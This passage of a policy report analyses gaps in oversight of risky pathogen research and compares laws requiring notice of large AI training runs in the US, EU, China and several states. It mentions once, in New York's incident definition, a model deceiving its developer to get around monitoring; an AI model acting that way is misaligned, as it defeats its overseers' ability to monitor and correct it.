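Privately funded work can also take longer to be reported. The 24-hour notice for suspected DGOF research applies to federally funded projects, so a privately funded one could begin in February, finish in the autumn and reach the funder's files only in the next annual report. The policy lets the review body audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers that come with grant proposals each year, but it has no similar check on the annual reports of private work.

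An institution with large federal grants has a strong reason to report honestly, since it could otherwise lose them for up to five years. A company with no such grants faces only a warning that failure to adopt equivalent oversight "may affect future eligibility" for federal funding and contracts. Even a company that a professor founds in a rented laboratory across the street from the university is a separate legal entity, and it owes no report unless it receives federal life sciences money itself.

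### The law that a full ban would need

According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all DGOF research by US entities requires "additional statutory action". A grant condition binds only those who accept the grant, and the executive branch cannot impose it on everyone else by rewriting it.

Section 5 of President Trump's Executive Order 14292 had already required the White House science office to produce a strategy within 180 days to govern, limit and track dangerous gain-of-function research that has no federal funding. Officials were to propose legislation where the government lacked the necessary powers. The deadline was 1 November 2025. More than eight months later, the July 2026 policy still listed this as future work for an interagency working group, which "will" explore regulatory, legislative or other measures for research that includes privately funded projects.

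The same order's deadline for replacing the 2024 policy also slipped. The science office had 120 days, until early September 2025, and took more than ten months longer. The Congressional Research Service (2025) warned in July 2025 that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research in the meantime. Officials gave priority to changing the terms of federal funding, which they could do alone, but that change was late too.

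The government might be able to extend its oversight to US institutions without federal funding by relying partly on existing powers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) advised it that this would mean finding the best legal approach and then writing regulations, and suggested the rules on human research subjects as a model. Those rules cover research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, provided the agency takes the administrative steps to apply them.

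A drug company that tests a medicine on volunteers at its own expense still deals with the Food and Drug Administration, because it cannot sell the medicine without the agency's approval. But someone who alters a virus to see what happens may have no product to sell, so the project would need an agency's approval only if a statute required it.

The bills that attracted most attention in 2025 covered only federally funded research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) lists S. 738, S. 854 and H.R. 1864 as examples of proposals for an independent federal review of, or a ban on, federally funded gain-of-function research. The last two are the Senate and House versions of the Risky Research Review Act, which would set up an independent board to decide on risky research that agencies want to fund. The board would take some judgement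 away from the funding agencies, which have an interest in their own programmes, but it would not reveal laboratories that work without federal funding. In July 2026 the administration was creating its own review body and still calling for a statute, so Congress had evidently not closed the gap by then.

### An extinct virus and a private sponsor

In March 2017 the US company Tonix Pharmaceuticals announced that it was developing a smallpox vaccine based on horsepox, a related virus that scientists had considered extinct for decades. Researchers at the University of Alberta in Canada had recreated the virus with modest funding from the company. Koblentz describes this as the first synthesis of any virus in the group that includes smallpox. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, and only two laboratories are known to hold it. David Evans, who led the Alberta work, told the World Health Organization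 that the synthesis "was a stark demonstration that this could also be done with variola virus", the cause of smallpox.

No dual-use rule in the United States or Canada required a review of the Tonix project beforehand. The US policies covered only institutions within the United States that received federal life sciences money, and Tonix received none when it commissioned the research. Canada's dual-use oversight did not cover the synthesis either. Koblentz attributes the lack of review to the exemption for privately funded research, which he calls a large and growing loophole.

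The loophole is real, but closing it would not have brought the horsepox experiment under the US dual-use policies of the time. Those policies listed smallpox but not horsepox, so an American university could have done the same work on a federal grant without triggering them. The experiment was outside the rules because of its sponsor, its location and its organism, and fixing only one of these gaps would still have left it out.

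Tonix argued that a horsepox vaccine could be safer than existing ones. Koblentz replied that newer smallpox vaccines already avoided the heart complications seen in an earlier US immunisation campaign, and that the US government, the only large enough customer, had shown no interest in paying for another type. He also doubted the safety argument's assumption that this particular strain was an ancestor of the virus in today's vaccines. He allowed that the research might help in the study of viral genes or of viruses that attack tumours. He complained that nobody independent had considered these points in advance, and one can accept that complaint even while disagreeing with his verdict. A committee chosen by the journal *PLoS One* did consider the dual-use risks, but only after the scientists had finished the work and written it up.

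Under the 2026 policy, the horsepox work might now have to be reported, depending on where it took place. Recreating an extinct agent is one of the policy's seven outcomes. Horsepox itself may not threaten society, but the main worry was that knowledge from the work could help someone do harm, and the policy's definition of serious consequences includes this kind of "information hazard". If the work qualified, a US university with federal grants would have to include it in its yearly report. Tonix could do the work in its own laboratory without reporting it, provided the company still had no federal life sciences funding. Whether the University of Alberta had to report it would depend on whether the university received such funding from the United States.

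The warning about future eligibility might have mattered more to Tonix than to most companies. Koblentz cites an estimate that a new smallpox vaccine and the plant to make it would cost between $750 million and $1.75 billion, and he argues that Tonix could not manage this without US government support. A company that hopes for a large federal contract has good reason to follow a voluntary standard. But the DNA for the horsepox project cost only about $100,000, which could come from a small firm, a donor or a crowdfunding campaign, and a sponsor of that size may never want anything from the government. Koblentz adds that such projects can bypass the scientific review that federal grant proposals go through, and that the exemption could attract scientists who want to avoid oversight.

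### The laboratory in Reedley

The horsepox work escaped review, but the company announced it in a press release and the scientists published a paper on it. By contrast, the federal government seems not to have known that the laboratory in Reedley, California, existed.

Jesalyn Harper, the city's only full-time code enforcement officer, came across the laboratory by chance in December 2022. Officials found almost 1,000 mice and samples of infectious diseases, including HIV, malaria, dengue, hepatitis and COVID-19. The laboratory belonged to Prestige Biotech, a company that sold pregnancy and COVID-19 tests. Greene thinks the company probably kept the samples to develop and check its products. According to Howell, a later inquiry by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified at least 20 infectious agents and found a freezer labelled "Ebola".

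Several authorities might have known about the place, and each had a reason why it did not:

- **Federal research funders** had given it no grant, so they received no applications or progress reports from it.
- **The Select Agent Program** covers none of the diseases that Greene names, and it has no duty to look for laboratories that hold unlisted agents.
- **The CDC's import permits** apply to infectious agents from abroad. Howell reports that the people involved were able to buy pathogens from accredited US suppliers.
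- **State and county health departments** did have rules that applied, on registering clinical laboratories and handling medical waste. The laboratory broke them by never coming forward.
- **The federal workplace safety agency** has rules to protect staff from pathogens in blood. Greene believes the laboratory probably broke those too, but here again the system relied on the employer to report problems.

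Reedley only partly supports the claim, for which it is often cited, that private laboratories are unregulated. The laboratory did not have to tell any federal agency that it existed, but state and county laws did cover it, and the operator ignored them. A new federal register that relied on laboratories to enrol themselves would probably have failed in the same way.

The business appears to have operated earlier in Fresno under the name Universal MediTech, and city officials there had flagged it for an investigation into badly stored chemicals. But they were dealing with a chemical storage problem, and no wider authority kept a list of private pathogen laboratories where officials could have looked up the company or recorded its move.

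In early 2026 investigators searched a Las Vegas house owned by the man accused of running the Reedley laboratory. He had been in federal custody since 2023, which gave officials more than two years to look into his affairs, but they searched the house only after several visitors reported becoming "deathly ill" there. Howell writes that the investigators collected more than 1,000 samples, but the FBI said in March that poor storage had badly degraded many of them and made it harder to identify their contents.

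A congressional committee that investigated Reedley concluded that nobody knows whether other unauthorised laboratories exist, because nobody monitors for them. It also judged the site inconsistent with a biological weapons programme. Howell disagrees, arguing that a hostile state could use less deadly agents for limited attacks and that the two sites might have been test beds for weapons designed with AI. She offers no direct evidence for this and accepts that the owner may be an opportunistic criminal. The known facts better fit a careless seller of test kits. Whatever his motive, the owner operated for years without appearing on a federal list.

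Howell urges Congress to pass two bills introduced in response. The Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act would require regular evaluations of high-containment laboratories and create a team to respond to suspicious ones. The STOP Health Threats Act would give local law enforcement the training and tools to recognise such sites. According to Greene, the Reedley laboratory probably should have followed biosafety level 3 practices but apparently did not. The second bill seems better suited to that case, because evaluations of high-containment laboratories might well overlook a warehouse that had never installed the containment.

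Local bans have the same weakness. The city council of San Carlos, also in California, voted in June 2023 to ban laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4. According to the commentary in CalMatters, people fear legal laboratories near their homes because they have no way of finding out which pathogens are inside, and this fear is behind such votes. But the ban applies most clearly to operators who openly build and label a level 3 facility, and it gives residents no information about what is in the buildings that remain.

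### What a funder sees abroad, and what it gives up

US agencies have often paid for research in other countries through *subawards*, in which an American grantee passes part of its grant to another institution. The agency learns about the foreign work from the grantee's application and progress reports, as NIH did with EcoHealth Alliance's project in Wuhan.

Such reports give the agency a partial view, and experts may read them differently. The Congressional Research Service describes a continuing dispute over an NIH-funded study there that combined parts of several bat coronaviruses. Some critics argue that the 2014 funding pause should have covered it. Others reply that the study did not make the virus more transmissible, since the original could already infect human cells. NIH reportedly concluded that the project did not meet the criteria for either the pause or the later review framework.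 People in Washington could argue about the experiment because an American agency had paid for it and had records of it.

The 2026 policy requires more information at the start. Applicants must name the key people on a project and their institutions, including foreign collaborators, describe any research planned abroad, and tell the agency if any of this changes. The agency then checks whether the project involves an *entity of concern*, a term that covers work in a country of concern and work outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. Federal money may not go to such research. If research in another country could threaten health or security and oversight there appears inadequate, the agency must assess the threat and the institution's ability to manage it before funding the research.

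The intelligence director and three cabinet secretaries had until 17 November 2026 to draw up the list of entities of concern, which they must review every year. They are to publish it "as appropriate", so they could keep part of it secret. A university couldn't check a proposed partner against the secret names and would have to rely on the funding agency to catch a match.

Even a complete public list would help an agency screen only the people named in an application. A collaborator might have another post that the application omits, or a laboratory might later use a technique from the project in work funded by its own government. The agency can ask questions while the grant lasts and withhold payment if the answers are unsatisfactory.

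A foreign laboratory that loses its US grant no longer owes the US government a progress report or a 24-hour notice about an unexpected result, and it may carry on with other funding. There is still a reasonable case for the funding ban, because the reports contained only what the grantees chose to write, and American money may have made possible some work that would not otherwise have happened. But if the number of risky foreign projects in US files falls after 2026, the files will not show whether there is less of this research or the United States has just stopped paying for it.

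### What governments declare to each other

Some information about foreign laboratories comes from their own governments. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. Since 1987 its members have exchanged declarations, known as confidence-building measures, which are due each April. A government is supposed to describe its laboratories at the highest containment level, its biological defence programme, unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and the plants that make vaccines for people.

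In the early 2020s only about half of the treaty's more than 180 members filed a declaration in a given year. The duty to file is political, members face no penalty for not filing, and no international body verifies the declarations. Some governments publish theirs, while others share them only with fellow members.

A full set of declarations would still be a poor guide to dual-use research. The forms mainly cover facilities and national programmes, so an altered flu virus in a university's level 3 laboratory could easily go unmentioned. A government also can't declare what it doesn't know about, so any gap in its domestic registers carries over into its declaration. The United States could not have told other countries about Reedley in April 2022, however honest its officials were.

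### Designs that exist only on a computer

The July 2026 policy largely leaves out research done entirely on a computer (*in silico*). Scientists can develop models and software, and even use them to design new forms of biological agents, without breaching the policy. The exemption does not apply if an entity of concern is involved, and the policy takes effect once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an actual agent in work that would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research.

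The trigger is therefore the step from the design to the laboratory. Suppose a team uses software to design a virus that evades existing vaccines and never proposes to make it. The policy does not prohibit the design. If the same team asks for a federal grant to build the virus, the investigator must answer for it in an attestation. But if the team publishes the design and a company without federal funding builds it, neither party has to report under this policy. (A select agent would still need registration.)

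There are sensible reasons for leaving computational research off the lists. A computer file cannot escape a lab and infect anyone, and much ordinary biology now uses predictive software. The Congressional Research Service notes that some critics of gain-of-function research recommend computer modelling as a safer substitute. A ban on risky modelling could remove that option too.

The exemption nevertheless fits badly with the rest of the policy. The policy's definition of serious consequences includes information hazards, and a workable design for a dangerous agent would be one. The exemption lets work on such a design go ahead until somebody proposes to build the agent, so the policy treats the information as harmless while it is easiest to copy. For now, the White House science office is to convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, including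 in silico research, but the policy does not require researchers to send the group anything.

### Rules that follow the pathogen

Many of these gaps exist because the duty to report depends on who funds the research. The obvious remedy is to base the duty on the pathogen or the activity instead. In 2023 both GAO and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended extending oversight to privately funded research in certain circumstances. Greene goes further and proposes a single agency with the power to require reports, control the sale of dangerous pathogens, audit laboratories and close bad ones. He compares this to the licensing of radioactive materials, and points to Canada and Switzerland as countries that oversee private laboratories and still have strong biotechnology industries.

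Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, fully in force since December 2015, requires a licence for most work with organisms in risk groups 2, 3 and 4, and with certain toxins. Group 2 contains microbes that rarely cause serious illness, such as common strains of salmonella, while group 4 includes Ebola. The law applies to companies, universities and government laboratories, whoever funds the research. It covers activities such as possession, storage, production, transfer and import, and holders of the most sensitive agents need security clearances. A private laboratory that cultured ordinary human pathogens would need a licence in Canada but might need no federal registration in the United States.

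Under Switzerland's Containment Ordinance, a laboratory that works with pathogens or genetically modified organisms must assess the risk and place the activity in one of four classes. It must notify the authorities of work in classes 1 and 2 and get their authorisation for work in classes 3 and 4. The system registers activities, so the authorities learn what a laboratory intends to do as well as what it stores.

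Evidence of how well people comply with these laws is limited. Canadian licence holders must report accidents that expose staff to infection, and the country's public health agency has published reports of several dozen such incidents a year. These reports suggest that many laboratories take the duty seriously, since there would be almost none if everyone ignored it. They do not show how many accidents go unreported, or how many laboratories never applied for a licence. Greene's opinion piece does not give compliance figures for either country.

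The Reedley laboratory is the best example of why a licence could help, because suppliers could have checked for one. Where anyone may buy a culture of an unlisted pathogen, a seller has no official document to ask for. If the law had allowed sales only to licence holders, a company without a licence would have had to deceive the supplier or find another source, and either might have left a trace. The benefit would have depended on what the laboratory bought, because a maker of test kits can do a lot of its work with patients' blood samples, and Canada's law exempts pathogens in such samples if nobody has cultured or extracted them.

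The horsepox synthesis is a harder test because it happened in Canada. The Canadian act had been fully in force for eleven months when Evans described the work to the World Health Organization in November 2016, yet the project fell outside the country's dual-use oversight. A licensing authority can check that a laboratory is secure and its staff competent, but the concern with horsepox was what other people might learn from a successful experiment, even if the laboratory had an excellent safety record.

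## Which laws require developers to report large training runs?

Like Canada's pathogen law, the laws on large training runs apply regardless of who pays for the work. Private companies pay for nearly all of the biggest runs, so a rule attached to government grants would miss most of them. The laws usually apply above a set amount of training compute. Their requirements vary widely, and most do not require a developer to report the run itself.

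### The US reporting rule of 2024

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make developers report large training runs, including planned ones. It covered companies working on "dual-use foundation models", powerful general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report it.

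The order set a threshold of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as genomes. On the European Commission's assumptions about chip speed, 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips could finish a 10^23 run in a little over three weeks, while a 10^26 run would need 100,000 of them for the same time. The lower threshold could therefore apply to a university or a small company, but the higher one applied only to the richest developers.

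Congress had passed no law on the subject, so the reporting duties relied mainly on the Defense Production Act. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes the Act as a Korean War-era law. Among other powers, the Act lets the president demand reports from any person to study whether US industry can support national defence.

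The Commerce Department's proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), treats AI largely as a matter of military supply. Commerce argued that makers of military equipment were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which companies could provide reliable models that an enemy could not easily disable. It also wanted the results of tests on whether models could help make biological weapons, partly because the defence industry had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models.

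The Act let Commerce start collecting information quickly. But the power to require reports does not include the power to stop a training run, and the next president could end the requirement.

On 26 January 2024 Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Act keeps the answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence. Commerce's notice confirms that the survey collected information but does not give the number of companies or any of their answers.

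The September 2024 proposal would have replaced this single survey with a regular procedure:

1. Four times a year, on fixed dates, a company would email Commerce if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one in the next six months. The same applied to acquiring a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.
2. Commerce would send questions about the training, the security of the model, who held its *weights* (the parameters that training produces) and how it had performed in safety tests. The company would have 30 days to answer.
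3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any further questions.
4. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this every quarter, and could stop after seven such confirmations in a row.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The low end was zero because hardly any model then in use had needed 10^26 operations to train. The rule was meant for the next generation of models, and Commerce expected to revise the thresholds as the technology advanced. A separate survey was to cover models trained on biological data.

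The cluster threshold is about 100,000 H100 chips. A company with half that number could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about 47 days, so it might have to report the run but not the cluster.

Quarterly reporting also left a small gap. Suppose a company had no plans on 15 April, decided on 20 April to train a model, and started on 1 June with 50,000 chips. Its next report would be due on 15 July, about three days before the run ended. Such cases would probably have been rare, because companies usually plan runs of that size months ahead, and the six-month forecast would have given the government early notice of most of them.

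President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule. It is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew the proposal, but no company has to report under it. A future president could try the same approach if the Defense Production Act, which expires unless Congress renews it, were in force at the time.

### Notification under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning broadly that they are among the most capable models and could cause harm on a large scale. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the US figure. Article 52 sets out the procedure:

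1. The developer estimates the training compute. The Commission's guidelines expect it to do so before the main training run starts.
2. It must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notice has to include the information that shows this.
3. The developer may argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute. It might show, for example, that the training went badly and produced a model far weaker than the leading ones.
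4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects the argument, the model counts as one with systemic risk.
5. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, whether the developer failed to notify it or the model is below the threshold but seems equally capable. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months.
6. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

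The wording of the second step makes advance notice possible. The run in the earlier example needs 2.25 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer settles the size of the model and the amount of training data on 1 March and plans to start training on 1 May, it knows on 1 March that the model will exceed the threshold. Its notice is due by 15 March, more than six weeks before training starts.

The developer can begin the run on 1 May even if the Commission has not replied. But notification brings further duties, including testing the model, reducing its risks, protecting it from theft and reporting serious incidents.

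The notification duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply fully.

It is unclear whether the Commission has published the required list, and there appears to be no public count of notifications. Without either, nobody outside the Commission can tell whether a particular developer has complied. Even a published list would lag behind what officials know, because a developer could reasonably claim that an unannounced model is a trade secret. For example, the Commission might know about a run that starts next month while the list shows only models already on sale.

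### Three state laws with the same threshold

In the United States, the mandatory rules now come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of that year.

California and New York use almost the same definitions. A *frontier developer* is someone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a *large* frontier developer, with more duties, if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* includes developers that have begun a run and intend to use that much computing power, so a company can qualify before training ends.

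New York originally defined large developers by their use of computing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change to a definition based on revenue, which reduced the number of companies with the additional duties. An AI start-up may raise billions from investors and spend much of it on training before it has much revenue. If its revenue last year was $50 million, it could train one of the largest models in the world without registering in New York. It would still have to publish a basic report when it released the model and report serious incidents to the state.

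Large developers in both states have to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they also publish a *transparency report* with its intended uses and a summary of the risk assessments. These reports identify models, but only at release, which is usually some time after training.

Of the two, only New York requires developers to register. The state opened its online portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The office in charge, DIGIT, is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The department has told large developers operating in New York to register by 1 January, according to National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*.

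The registration section reads rather like a licensing law. No large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement, as set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), contains only the following:

- the company's name and the other names it trades under
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices
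- its main owners (those with at least 5 per cent of a private company, or 50 per cent of a public one)
- three people for officials to contact

The state does not require companies to list their models, training runs or data centres in this statement. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information changes materially. A new training run changes none of that information, so a company could start five runs in two years without updating its entry.

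DIGIT must publish the names of the companies that register, and the list will probably be short and unsurprising. Officials will mainly use it for the legal purpose that McKernon and colleagues described, which is to know whom to contact and who owns the company. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs. Over a full year, the daily fine adds up to $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company that has to register. A large developer is more likely to register to stay on good terms with the state than to avoid the fine.

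Officials may learn more from the confidential reports on internal use. Large developers in both states must summarise any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models inside the company, normally every three months. They send these summaries to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to DIGIT in New York. DIGIT currently requires them within 30 days of each quarter's end. A company that uses a model only to speed up its own research might mention it only in one of these summaries.

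These reports can arrive well after the training, as a hypothetical timetable shows. A large developer registers in New York in December 2026 and starts a run above 10^26 operations on 1 February 2027. The run ends in April. The company's engineers begin using the model in May, and the public gets it in September.

The company registers its name and address with New York in December, and the registration rules require nothing more when the run starts. The first filing to cover this model is probably the second-quarter summary, due by 30 July, six months after training began. It covers the model only if the company has assessed the risks of using it internally. The company publishes the transparency report in September. California would receive much the same information on a similar schedule, but without the company registration.

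A state could first learn of an unreleased model from a safety incident report. New York requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York's definition includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

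New York's main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only to large developers. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they have the same duty to report incidents.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from New York's public records law. From 2028, DIGIT will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information on incidents. This protects security details and trade secrets, but it will make it hard for outsiders to tell which companies report diligently and which hardly report at all.

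The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that Illinois's law has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits of whether developers comply. An auditor with access to a company's records could find a large run that no summary mentioned. Whether the state learns of it depends on what the auditor must examine and report.

### China's filings for public services

China has required filings since 2023, but its rules apply to services offered to the public. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a company must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers most public chatbots. The company applies through a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

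The measures refer to an earlier regulation on recommendation algorithms, under which a filing includes the provider's name, the algorithm's type and field of use, and a self-assessment. Officials also examine where the training data came from and whether the system produces prohibited content, such as political material or discrimination. In practice, companies generally complete the process before launching a chatbot, so it works more like licensing than simple filing.

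China's regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the process, and it had listed 302 by the end of 2024. Few other public registers of AI have hundreds of entries. The number of listed services doesn't show how many large training runs took place, because the list can include a modest customer-service chatbot or several services from the same company.

The duty to file does not depend on how much computation a developer uses. The measures also exclude companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory could therefore train a very large model for its own researchers without filing it, while a company with a small public chatbot would have to file. Chinese officials may still learn of large runs in other ways, such as through contacts with leading companies.

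The difference comes from why each government wants the filing. China uses its filing mainly to check what a system might tell the public, so it makes sense to wait until there is a service to test. The filing is much less useful to an official who wants advance notice that someone is about to train an unusually capable model.

### What Washington has proposed since

The federal government has returned to the subject but has not yet created a new reporting duty. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* describes Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 as setting up a voluntary process in which developers work with the government on the security implications of their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order does not require formal licensing or advance clearance.

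In May, the White House dropped an earlier draft at the last minute after technology executives lobbied against it, according to CPO Magazine. That draft had more compulsory elements and allowed up to 90 days for a national security review of a model. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but none of these amounts to notice of a planned training run.

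A voluntary arrangement can still give officials useful information, perhaps earlier than a badly timed legal duty would. The leading companies have reasons to stay on good terms with the US government and may want help protecting their models from foreign spies. But a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule, and one that declines may still have something to report.

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. Like the state laws, it applies to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. It covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those duties could produce considerable information about models, but they would not require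 developers to announce a training run beforehand.

The July version would also have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the same areas. When a federal law overrides state law like this, it is called *pre-emption*. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a different version, in which the federal rules would be a minimum and states could keep stricter ones. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

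The choice between the two versions could determine what the states learn. New York's internal-use summaries look like risk transparency, so the ban in the July version would probably stop a state from introducing them after that version became law. New York's company registration is harder to classify, since a name and an address reveal nothing about risk. Under a federal minimum, New York's 72-hour deadline would stay in force alongside a 15-day federal one because it is clearly stricter. Courts would find it harder to compare, for instance, a state audit with a broader but less frequent federal audit.

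Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on *recursive self-improvement*, where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. If the final text requires those disclosures during development, federal officials might learn about some training runs before the models are released. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which helps a bill that protects stricter state laws, but President Trump could veto it.

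The president has opposed state regulation for some time. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that his administration opposed a Utah bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, that had the same 10^26 threshold. The bill then died in the state senate. Fiefia intends to try again, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

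At the debate Keith covered, the technology industry's representative, Matt Schruers, argued for a consistent national approach because conflicting state rules are costly, particularly for small businesses. That complaint is reasonable for state AI laws in general, but it has much less force against the frontier laws in California and New York, which apply only to developers that can afford a 10^26 run and largely copy each other. Fiefia objected to a proposal to freeze state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". His point has some force here, since three years before the debate no US state had a reporting law of this kind and the federal order was a month old.

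### Where a developer must report at the end of 2026

| Regime | Trigger | Who reports | When | To whom | What the public sees | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce proposal | Run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 per second | Developer or cluster owner | Quarterly, with plans for the next six months | Commerce Department | Nothing | Never final; order revoked in January 2025 |
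| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Developer of a general-purpose model for the EU market | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will | European Commission | The law requires a list of models | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Frontier developer | At release; internal-use summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services, or the developer's website | Safety frameworks and release reports | In force since January 2026 |
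| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Frontier developer; only large ones register | Company registration before developing or operating; summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours | DIGIT, or the developer's website | List of companies, safety frameworks and release reports | Portal open; law takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | Frontier developer | Similar to California, with added audits | State authorities | Safety frameworks | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
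| China's interim measures | Public generative AI service that could influence opinion | Service provider | Generally before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | List of services | In force since August 2023 |
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 operations | Developer | Sponsor is revising the duties | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | House bill |

The European Commission is the only authority in the table with a legal right to be told about a particular run before it starts. In the hypothetical New York timetable, the developer started training on 1 February. If it had decided the size of the run by 1 December and planned to sell the model in Europe, its notice to the Commission would have been due on 15 December, about seven weeks before training started. New York might have had to wait until the end of July to be told.

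The Commission's early notice of a training run depends on the developer's plans for the model. A company that decides late in the process to offer a model in Europe, or trains one only for its own use elsewhere, may have no duty to notify the Commission beforehand. American officials may hear of the same run through the voluntary federal process or from the company, but no US law now in force requires the company to tell them in advance.

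Even a developer that follows the EU rule can notify the Commission after training has ended. Suppose it plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, on 10,000 H100 chips, which would take about 21 days. On day 20 the model is still improving, so the developer decides to continue until day 30, bringing the total to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The two weeks start on day 20, when the developer first knows that the model will exceed the threshold, so the notice is due on day 34, four days after training ends.

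## What do governments know about data centres, chips and cloud customers?

Every reporting law on training runs relies on the developer to realise that a run qualifies and report it. An authority that wants a second source can keep records of what a large run needs: a building with enough electricity, thousands of specialised chips and, if the developer rents the chips, a contract with a cloud provider.

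Data centres, chips and cloud customers are easier to register than models. There is no finished model to inspect until training ends, and afterwards it is a file that people can copy. A data centre stays at one address and uses power every day. Manufacturing, selling and shipping a chip creates records, as does billing a cloud customer. These records can show that a company was able to carry out a large training run, but usually not whether it did.

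### Europe's energy returns

The EU has the closest thing to a compulsory register of data centres, though it created the scheme to save energy and water. Operators must report every year to a European database on each site whose computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024 and the second by 15 May 2025, according to *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper.

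About 770 data centres reported in the first round, in 2024, or roughly 36 per cent of those eligible, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The number eligible, just over 2,000, is an estimate. If the true number were 2,500, the share would fall to 31 per cent. The Commission does not appear to have published a comparable share for later rounds.

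Operators and governments both contributed to the gaps. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that worries about confidentiality compromised the second round. A return can indicate how much capacity a site has and how heavily customers use it, which is useful to a rival. Uptime also describes concerns about the reporting process and the required formats. Some governments had trouble collecting the data at all, as the Irish Examiner's *Report criticises Ireland's 'struggle to implement necessary systems'* describes. The Netherlands published its data first and more openly than any other member state, which exposed persistent errors. Other countries' returns may be no better, but outsiders have had less chance to check them.

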